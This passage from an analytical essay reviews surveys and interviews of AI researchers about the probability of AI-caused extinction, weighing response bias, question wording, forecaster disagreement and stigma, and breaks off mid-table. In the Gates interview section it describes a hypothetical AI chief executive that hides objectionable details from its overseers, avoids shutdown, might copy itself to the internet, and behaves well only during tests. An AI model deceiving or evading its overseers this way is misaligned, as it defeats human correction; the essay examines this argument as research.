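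These answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. A poll that the news site Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026 is a poor substitute. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% of the poll's 103 respondents found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. "Very plausible" is also not a probability, and a "major risk" need not be extinction.

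### How far the wording moves the answers

AI Impacts asks about the arrival of human-level machines in two ways. Some respondents estimate when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimate when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but respondents put it decades later. The dates below are those by which respondents collectively gave each outcome a 50% chance.

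| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The team says it doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of the customers, laws and unions that would keep a human working as a nurse or a judge, although the question is about what machines could do. Someone could quote either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey as the researchers' forecast. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, summed up the 2023 results as "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

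The extinction answers contain a smaller contradiction of the same kind. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from that cause cannot be more probable than one from AI in general. In 2023, however, the median was 10% for the question that mentioned loss of control and 5% for the general one. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself, but random assignment should have made the groups alike. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error, in which a specific story can seem more likely than a vaguer one that includes it.

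Grace responds by asking the question in several ways and claiming only what holds for every wording. In 2023 the median answer to each of the four questions, including the one about extremely bad outcomes, was at least 5%. If the typical respondent sees a 5% chance within 100 years, the chance over all time must be at least as large. This supports the statement that the median respondent put the risk at several per cent, but the second digit of any published figure means very little.

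### The nine in ten who did not reply

When Grace announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called lilly objected to the 15% response rate. She argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and their answers would have been different. This objection about participation bias became stronger when the response rate fell to 10% in the next survey.

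A low response rate is normal for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 that found a median rate of 26%, but implied a rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This shows only that other surveys have the same problem. Grace has better evidence about who answered in 2023 and what they did once they started. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and respondents answered on average 96% of the questions they saw, so few people quit when extinction came up. Even if the least worried 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped the question, the true median would still have been 5%.

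She also looked separately at people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have filled in the questionnaire because of an interest in the subject, and their median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest, which limits how many AI safety specialists can have been among them. This is good evidence that worried activists did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that researchers who find the whole subject silly recognised the survey and deleted the e-mail. In 2024 Grace invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they had declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

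If only 30% of all the invited researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, response bias could raise that share to 51% of respondents only if the worried were about 2.4 times as likely to reply as the rest. In 2023 the largest difference that Grace reports between demographic groups was for women, who replied at about 66% of the usual rate. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often, which lowered the result because they were more worried than average. A 2.4-fold difference between people with different opinions is possible, but it would be surprising when the invitation does not mention the risk.

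Self-selection was much stronger in a later study of a Harvard audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question from people who had chosen to attend an event on existential risk from AI. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. According to the study, the wording, answer format and date also differed, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

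In 2024 about 760 researchers with papers at leading venues put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more, and about 390 put it at 25% or more. Even if everyone who did not respond would have answered zero, the worry would not be confined to a few eccentrics.

The team thinks its sample contains too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies have published less and less at the six venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That would make the predicted dates earlier, but it could raise or lower the estimates of harm.

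### Funders and leading questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and now treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear war. Critics of the movement say that its interest in speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The article also objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea.

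Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, and she thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias in order to please a funder with a biased result. In 2022 she also sent invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including Oxford's and MIRI's. Response rates were about 8–9% for all the logos, although she did not run this as a careful experiment. Her answer deals well with the suspicion that someone skewed the results to suit funders. But people who worry about extinction also chose the questions, and even if they were completely honest, they could have given the subject more prominence than their respondents would.

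The order of the questions offers a partial check on the effect of mentioning extinction. Half of the respondents in 2023 considered misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule before the survey gave extinction as an example of a risk, and the direct question about it came at the end. But every question that produced the 5% and 10% medians contains the word "extinction", so comparing those medians cannot show what people would have said without the prompt. When University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question instead, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something else.

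### What a guess of 5% is worth

Another objection is that people who are not used to small probabilities write "5%" when they mean "hardly any chance". Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that a group of respondents gave probabilities of extinction nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they saw examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and had to answer in the form "1 in X". A drop that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

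Grace replies that somebody rounding a tiny number to a whole percentage would choose 0 or 1 and has no reason to choose 5. The many answers of 10%, 20% and 50% are even harder to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. She adds that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't. These are good reasons to believe respondents meant what they wrote, but they don't show that respondents would give the same numbers in a different format. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random group the lightning examples.

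Even a sincere and stable estimate may be wrong. The philosopher Émile Torres, quoted by BreezyScroll, said of the 2023 survey that such polls "don't have a good track record", and research from 2012 found that experts were no better than laypeople at predicting AI over the long term. Grace largely agrees, saying there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that, because experts disagree so widely, their individual estimates must be inaccurate on average. She still thinks the survey is useful because people used to say that nobody working in AI was worried, and because any AI policy, including doing nothing, rests on somebody's guess about the future. These are good reasons to ask researchers, but they don't support a calculation that depends on the risk being 10% rather than 2%.

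### Forecasters with a record

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get round the problem by putting the same questions to experts and to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events whose outcomes are now known. In late spring 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article from that September, published in Greek on Insider.gr, describes the institute's polls as the best attempt Bloomberg knows of to answer such questions. The article's own answer to whether AI will kill us all is "probably not", though it describes the odds as still worryingly high.

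The institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, shows how far apart the two groups can be:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |

The experts' 3% may be compatible with AI Impacts' higher medians, because the tournament set a deadline and left out disempowerment. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates are harder to reconcile, because both groups answered the same question. Experts know more about the technology, but people who expect AI to be enormously powerful are also more likely to work on it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away. Several of the Forecasting Research Institute's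 newer questions will have answers sooner. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

Forecasters also differ in what they mean by "catastrophe". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a panel of 272 experts assembled by two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. But its definition included any harm that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina caused losses of that size. The institute's threshold of 10% of humanity is about 800 million deaths.

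### Anonymous answers and public silence

AI Impacts does not publish names with the answers, so a researcher who writes 25% risks nothing among colleagues and gains neither funding nor attention. If self-interest explains the worry researchers express, they should express less of it under these conditions. Nobody knows what the same people say in public, so this can't be checked, but the answers do show that a good deal of concern remains when there is no audience to impress. A respondent could still exaggerate to influence policy, but that seems unlikely for people who had hardly thought about the subject.

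Far fewer researchers than the 51% speak publicly about extinction, and most of the difference may be due to inattention rather than stigma. People who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median of 5% when asked, but they had no reason to speak about it beforehand, so their earlier silence was not preference falsification.

The survey results over time fit the stigma explanation somewhat better. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while public warnings from prominent researchers became far more common. If private estimates barely changed while public statements did, the subject had probably become easier to talk about. But the median moves only in jumps, so it could have hidden a real rise in worry. The pool of respondents also changed in 2023, and the few researchers who issued the warnings may have changed their minds while the rest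 did not.

A survey could test reticence directly by telling a random half of the respondents that their names would appear beside their answers. If that half gave lower probabilities, or declined the question more often, the difference would measure how much respondents hold back when they are named. AI Impacts already uses random groups to measure the effect of small changes in wording, but its surveys do not compare named answers with unnamed ones.

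## Surveys that ask what worries researchers, and what they think colleagues believe

Only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main concern in the University College London (UCL) survey mentioned earlier. Respondents answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in June and July 2024, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Five months later, 51% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. People on either side of the argument can therefore quote a large survey from the same year.

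### An open question and 51 categories

The UCL team drew its sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. The team found 165,226 authors of AI papers posted since 2020 and e-mailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. These authors are a broader group than the conference authors AI Impacts invites, because they include scientists who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

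O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the number invited. Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote something in the box. The team offered no payment and ran the survey only in English. It assumes that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. Anyone who dismisses AI Impacts' results because of a 10% response rate has at least as good a reason to dismiss these.

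Somebody then had to turn 3,718 free answers into percentages. The team tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team later reduced to 51, and a single answer could go into as many as three. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes her work as the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. These are some of the results:

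| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

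Existential risk comes sixteenth in the full list, but its position depends on how finely the team divided the answers. One respondent wrote about the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which AI Impacts would have counted together with extinction, and the UCL team put it in a category of its own. Another wrote, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", and that went under safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, though the team left the term undefined.)

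Some answers fall into more than one category, so the categories' percentages can't simply be added. Existential risk and alignment together account for at least 4.0% of the answers, if everyone who mentioned the first also mentioned the second, and at most 7.4%, if nobody mentioned both. The higher figure would put the combined category fourth, just above jobs. Adding superintelligence, safety and disempowerment gives at most 12.0%, which would put it first, but merging malicious use and misuse in the same way gives up to 20.5%. The ranking therefore depends on which categories are merged. The main finding doesn't, because at least about 88% of the answers fall outside all five of the categories closest to existential risk.

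### How 3% and 51% can both be right

Karanam answers the question in her title with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the open question asked for only one worry and so left out nearly all of each respondent's others. The same reasoning would imply that more than 95% of AI researchers are not concerned about bias and 96% are not concerned about privacy. Yet in the UCL team's own results, when respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among the top three, although only 4.0% of the open answers had mentioned privacy.

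The AI Impacts and UCL results could both be accurate for the same group of researchers. In a hypothetical group of 100 who answer both surveys, 51 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. When UCL asks for their greatest worry, 11 of the 100 write about malicious use, 10 about misuse, 9 about misinformation, 7 about jobs, 60 about other things, and only 3, all from the 51, about extinction. The other 48 think extinction is a real possibility but worry more about something else, perhaps fraud, which they consider certain because it is already happening.

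The example removes the contradiction, but the 48 still seem to rank their worries strangely, since a 10% chance of extinction implies far more expected deaths than fraud is likely to cause. Some of them may worry most about harms they can see or help to prevent. Others may not take their own 10% very seriously, which would fit the way small changes in wording move such estimates. A few may have been thinking of disempowerment and described it in the open box as a concentration of power. Embarrassment could also play a part, because it is easier to give a number when asked about extinction than to bring the subject up. But this explanation is weaker because neither team published respondents' names. To tell these possibilities apart, a team would have to ask the same people both questions and have them explain their answers.

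| Question | What it measures | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: how likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Strength of belief | About half of respondents put it at 10% or more | Extinction is researchers' main worry |
| UCL: what one thing most worries you? | First priority | Few respondents put extinction first | Researchers are not concerned about extinction |
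| UCL: which of these harms could AI cause? | Breadth of concern | Researchers and the British public choose the same three leading harms | Researchers think those harms are the most serious |

The UCL and AI Impacts surveys largely agree on priorities, and respondents to both ranked misinformation well above alignment. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. This can be confused with an unrelated figure, also 51%, for the share who give extinction a 10% chance.

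### Do a few powerful voices misrepresent the profession?

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the public debate with extreme promises and threats, while most researchers treat AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers come from how people use it. They take the word "normal" from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that AI should be understood this way.

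The answers support this as a claim about priorities. Anyone who learned about AI researchers only from warnings of extinction would be surprised that more of them named hype than extinction as their chief worry. The claim is weaker about beliefs. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, may be unusual in how much he talks about the risk, but his considered estimate of 10–20% includes the 18.3% average from AI Impacts' latest survey. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects catastrophe unless companies stop, is much further from that average. The UCL team also did not measure how much news coverage each kind of risk receives, so its survey alone cannot compare coverage with researchers' views.

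The team then recommends that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". This doesn't follow from a count of worries. Few people would name a house fire as their greatest fear, but towns still pay for fire brigades. How much a government should spend on a risk depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone can prevent it, and the open question didn't cover any of these.

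Nearly a quarter of the researchers' answers named malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use as a worry, all of which place the fault with someone other than the researcher. Karanam points out that this matches the position of technology enthusiasts who want governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development. Two-thirds of respondents also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects in the world, which is some evidence against the cynical interpretation that researchers are shifting the blame to protect their own work.

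Another way to look for self-interest is to compare employers. According to Karanam, the share who named existential risk was about the same in universities and companies. If company researchers were hiding their fears to protect a product, or exaggerating them to advertise it, we might expect a difference. But fewer than a quarter of respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, and 3% of such a group is only about 25 people, so the survey could easily have missed a difference. A sample of company researchers in general is also weak evidence about frontier companies. The team did find that company researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI.

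Beliefs about the technology made a clearer difference. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. The honest-disagreement explanation predicts this pattern, since people who doubt that AGI will ever arrive have little reason to fear it and would understandably be annoyed by talk of it.

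### Hope and worry in the same people

Researchers look optimistic in surveys that ask for an overall verdict on AI. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public in a separate British poll. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues likewise found that the 1,013 experts surveyed were far more positive than Americans in general. But they also found that both groups want more personal control over AI and worry that government oversight will be too lax.

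The same person can expect great benefits and great harm from AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, who grouped respondents statistically by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive. Most AI experts can therefore be optimistic and still have a great deal of concern, so optimism about AI in general is poor evidence of what someone thinks about catastrophe.

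O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Half of the UCL respondents called AGI inevitable, which is compatible with this view if AGI comes from methods that nobody has invented yet. When asked to choose, 77% of the AAAI respondents prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. This can be evidence that researchers are cautious, but it doesn't show much about whether they worry about extinction, because someone who worries only about unreliable medical software would make the same choice.

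### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

To detect pluralistic ignorance, a survey has to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues did this in May and June 2022 in a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They published the results of the survey, called the NLP Community Metasurvey, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). They modelled it on a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that the received wisdom in a field rests on "what most people think most people think".

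Respondents read 32 statements, including the one about catastrophe, and chose between agreeing, weakly agreeing, weakly disagreeing and disagreeing. There was no neutral option, but they could say that they were not well enough informed or that the question made no sense. After each group of statements, they guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each one, choosing from five ranges. To compare the guesses with the real answers, the team counted each range as its midpoint, so a guess of 0–20% became 10%.

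| Statement | Agreed | Average guess | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% | −19 |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | −16 |
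| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | −2 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% | +1 |

Respondents' average guess about their colleagues' views on catastrophe was almost exactly right. If NLP researchers had been privately worried and had each believed they were nearly alone, the average guess should have been well below 36%. This result is more convincing because respondents made large errors on other questions, which shows that the method could detect a field misjudging itself. More than four-fifths of researchers wanted to learn more from neighbouring sciences, but only 11% of respondents guessed that the share was that high. Respondents also thought the field was much keener on scaling than it was, perhaps because the enthusiasts were louder. Michael and colleagues suggest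 that people who doubted the value of NLP research may have been less likely to say so publicly. Something like the silence that the stigma explanation describes may therefore have existed in this field in 2022, but about the value of its research rather than about catastrophe.

An average can be accurate even when many of the guesses behind it are wrong. Three people who guess 10%, 30% and 70% have an average of 37%, even though the first thinks almost nobody agrees and the third thinks most people do. Individual errors were large. In an earlier version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report that across all the statements, respondents who were completely confident in their guesses missed by 20.9 points on average, and those who were only slightly confident missed by 18.5. People who have no idea also tend to guess near 50%, which would raise the average. If the better-informed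 respondents had guessed 25% and the rest 50%, the average could still have come out at 37% by luck. The average also combines the guesses of people who found a catastrophe plausible with those of people who didn't, while pluralistic ignorance concerns what the first group thought about its own numbers.

The 36% figure is uncertain. The team analysed answers from 327 people, about 5% of the 6,323 who had published enough to qualify. It recruited them partly through Twitter and conference stickers. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the field's main professional association. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the true share was lower, and respondents were overestimating their colleagues' concern.

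Agreeing with the statement about catastrophe doesn't reveal a respondent's p(doom), because "plausible" can mean anything from "possible" to "likely", as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. The statement also compares the catastrophe to nuclear war, which humanity could survive, so it concerns catastrophic risk and not necessarily existential risk. IFLScience missed this distinction when it reported that a significant proportion of the field believed AI could lead to "humanity's destruction". In their comments, some respondents said that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and that they would have agreed to something milder. Some thought it ridiculous that anyone would let an AI launch missiles, while others imagined a faulty warning system making a tense situation worse. Women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) agreed more often than average. Michael and colleagues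 suggest that they may have been thinking of the harm that technology already does to these groups, a worry that has little to do with superintelligence.

These answers are also more than four years old. The team collected them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and before the open letters of 2023, which made it much easier to see who was worried. In 2023, Michael and colleagues wondered how far opinion had moved since the survey, and pointed to claims that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI. Researchers' guesses about what their colleagues believe may have become more accurate since then, as more people stated their views, or less accurate, if researchers took the most outspoken people on each side to be typical.

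Even in 2022, accurate guesses about colleagues' opinions would not have ruled out preference falsification, because respondents estimated how others would answer a survey, not what they would say at a conference or in a job interview. A researcher could know that about a third of the field found a catastrophe plausible and still keep quiet because people from the other two-thirds would review her papers. In their 2022 version, Michael and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a young researcher avoids a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers to reject the work.

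## Interviews with researchers, and which arguments they accept

Questionnaires record how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, but rarely why. In February and March 2022, a few months before the NLP survey, Vael Gates explained two of the main arguments for catastrophic risk to 97 AI researchers in one-on-one interviews and discussed their objections. Gates was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with a recent Berkeley doctorate in computational cognitive science, according to Stanford's *Vael Gates*. Gates was therefore a fellow academic, but not a machine learning specialist.

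### Who took part

According to the project's *Interviews* page, Gates chose 92 of the 97 researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and took the other five from outside recommendations. In a Stanford talk about the main group of 86, Gates (2022) said that the first e-mail did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who already cared about them. The median age of the 97 was about 30; 87 were men, and 38 were doctoral students. Few worked on AI safety, unlike the 17 specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024).

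The interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began by asking what excited and worried people about AI, and then what the world would look like in at least 50 years, a question most of them had never considered. Gates then asked whether AI would ever be able to replace every human worker, including a chief executive or a scientist, and if so when. At some point, 73 of the 97 said it would happen. Thirty said it never would, but nine of those 30 also gave a date. The core questions did not cover career incentives, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about the pressure to stay quiet.

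### Two arguments about an AI chief executive

Gates then asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive with instructions to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people, keep the company solvent and limit side effects. People find it hard to translate wishes like these into mathematics that a machine can optimise, and it may still be hard when machines are much more capable. The researchers had to judge the argument, known as the alignment problem, that very capable systems will not pursue quite the goals their designers had in mind, and that this is dangerous.

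The second argument concerned instrumental incentives, which are reasons to pursue things that help with almost any goal. The AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs human approval, but the humans only want a one-page memo, so it leaves out whatever might make them object. Nobody has programmed it to survive, but it can't finish its task if people switch it off, a point also made in the research agenda by Russell and colleagues.

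| Argument | People who answered | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 95 | 55 (58%) | 58 (61%) |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 (60%) | 51 (56%) |

The percentages in each row add up to more than 100 because some people wavered. For the alignment problem, the two counts, 55 and 58, add up to 113, but only 95 people answered, so at least 18 of them called the argument both valid and invalid. At least 15 did the same for instrumental incentives. In the detailed comparisons, Gates and the analyst Maheen Shermohammed counted anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the argument. Counting anyone who ever said "invalid" as rejecting it would turn a majority in favour of each argument into a majority against it, so these interviews do not show whether most researchers accept or reject the case for catastrophic risk.

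Gates also took part in the debate. When researchers said that people could physically stop an AI, Gates often replied that a system as clever as a human might expect this and copy itself to the internet first. Some researchers may have agreed out of politeness, because Gates plainly took the danger seriously. Both questions also combined two claims. A researcher could accept that systems will miss their designers' intentions, which already happens, and still doubt that this is dangerous. One person did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and nobody checked all of it.

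### The objections

Researchers who rejected the alignment argument often said that engineers would solve the problem in their normal work, or that developers would test systems before releasing them. Others said that perfect alignment was unnecessary, or that people's aims conflict too. The most common objections to the second argument were that nobody would design a system's objective that way and that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system.

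Most of these objections are predictions about what engineers will do. The objection about testing is a good answer to the alignment problem taken alone, because a system with the wrong goals is an ordinary fault if people can observe it and switch it off. The objection works less well if instrumental incentives are real, since a system with a reason to avoid shutdown also has a reason to behave well during tests. The disagreement depends largely on whether dangerous behaviour would become visible while people could still correct it. In 2022 Gates could not point to an existing system that resisted shutdown in this way, and was sympathetic to researchers who said that the failures of future systems are hard to predict so far in advance.

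Seventeen interviewees said that misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 said that advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thought the news had affected some of these answers.

### Interest and lasting effects

Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 (24%) were potentially interested and three already did such work. But Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never arrive, because the question might frustrate them. If nobody else was interested, the share among all 97 researchers interviewed was 13%.

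Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. People who declined said that they had other priorities and skills, that they wanted to see examples in current systems, or that they were not at the forefront of the field. One had tried long-term safety research and found it depressing, partly for lack of a community. These are mostly ordinary reasons for scientists not to change subject. Embarrassment is not among them, although few people would admit to it in an interview. The wish for a specific research question suggests that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had not reached everyone six years after its publication.

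In July 2022 Gates e-mailed the 86 people in the main group, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take some new action at work. None of those 12 were among the 13 who had said they were interested in alignment research. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2023), Gates describes both the response rate and the 51% as surprisingly high.

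The question did not ask how the researchers' beliefs had changed, so the 51% can't be read as the share who became more worried. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the second group may have accepted the argument later, and others may have become more confident in their objections.

### Caution in the transcripts

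Gates published 83 anonymised transcripts. Eleven people had agreed to publication before their interviews, and 72 of the 82 who answered the July e-mail agreed afterwards. The other ten refused, even with their names removed. They may have just wanted privacy, but if any of them refused because of what they had said about risk, the published transcripts make researchers look more candid than they were.

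Two of the 11 people whose transcripts Gates released first, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, later allowed Gates to use their names. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), Duvenaud traces his interest in his subject to the website of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, which he calls "a really underrated resource", a phrase that suggests he knew others thought less of it. The anonymous researcher in *Interview with cvgig* (2022) hedges before answering the question about benefits and risks, saying "my answer might be a little bit divergent again, because I'm a computational neuroscientist". Both speakers are aware that their views differ from their colleagues', but the remarks are weak evidence of stigma because neither is about catastrophe.

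Films were a more common source of discomfort. Gates reported that researchers were often frustrated by the public's fears and said things like "this is not a Terminator situation here". Gates agreed that the films were misleading and explained that the danger would come from an indifferent machine, not a hateful one. Even researchers who accept the underlying argument may avoid the subject if they dislike the comparison and want to keep others from making it.

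Gates asked 41 of the researchers what they would change about their colleagues' views. Of these, 18 wanted their colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, and 13 said AI was overhyped. Those 18 presumably thought their colleagues cared too little, as pluralistic ignorance would lead us to expect. But "ethics or safety" includes privacy and bias, and the colleagues may really have been indifferent.

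Gates also found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Those who accepted them also had a higher average h-index, a measure of how often other scientists cite a researcher's papers. This fits the stigma explanation, because if stigma keeps people quiet, those with secure reputations should find it easier to speak. However, researchers in leading departments may also just hear more about the subject. The correlation could also be a coincidence, because the analysis compared at least 366 pairs of variables. Two unrelated variables have a probability of about 0.0018 of showing a correlation this strong, so chance alone would produce about 0.7 such correlations among 366 pairs.

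### Which texts researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns then tested introductions to AI safety on a new group, as they report in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They asked about 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to read or watch eight pieces and to rate each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. The overall order, from most to least preferred, was:

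1. Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI"
2. Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI"
3. Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns"
4. John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment"
7. Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning"
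8. Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI"

Gates and Burns conclude that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and they asked for empirical evidence. Several of the low-ranked pieces were popular among effective altruists, so people trying to persuade researchers had been recommending texts that researchers disliked.

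This could be a preference for a style, for authors with professional standing, or for milder claims. One commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* suspected that readers call an idea insightful when it comes from somebody they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger, and suggested swapping the authors' names to find out. Gates agreed that status was important but said the team probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers to do this. Gates's own talk succeeded even though Gates was not an AI researcher, which is some evidence against the suspicion. But Gates was also running the study and had not yet paid the participants.

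Another commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so readers may have liked them best because they contained the least to object to. The same people rated all eight pieces in a fixed order, so an early piece could affect their opinion of a later one. The test shows which introductions machine learning researchers liked, but it did not measure whether the researchers became more concerned about catastrophe.

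In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates suspects that interviewers need to be fairly "in-group" and says "status markers" such as a Stanford post were among the things that probably helped in the interviews. Researchers may have listened to arguments from a Stanford academic that they would have ignored from a stranger.

### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned Gates's conversations into a questionnaire. Severin Field took 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and rewrote the nine most common as statements. He sent the survey to 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded, a rate of about 10%. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the results for eight of the nine, with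 the average rating for each professional group:

| Statement | Agreed, all groups | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
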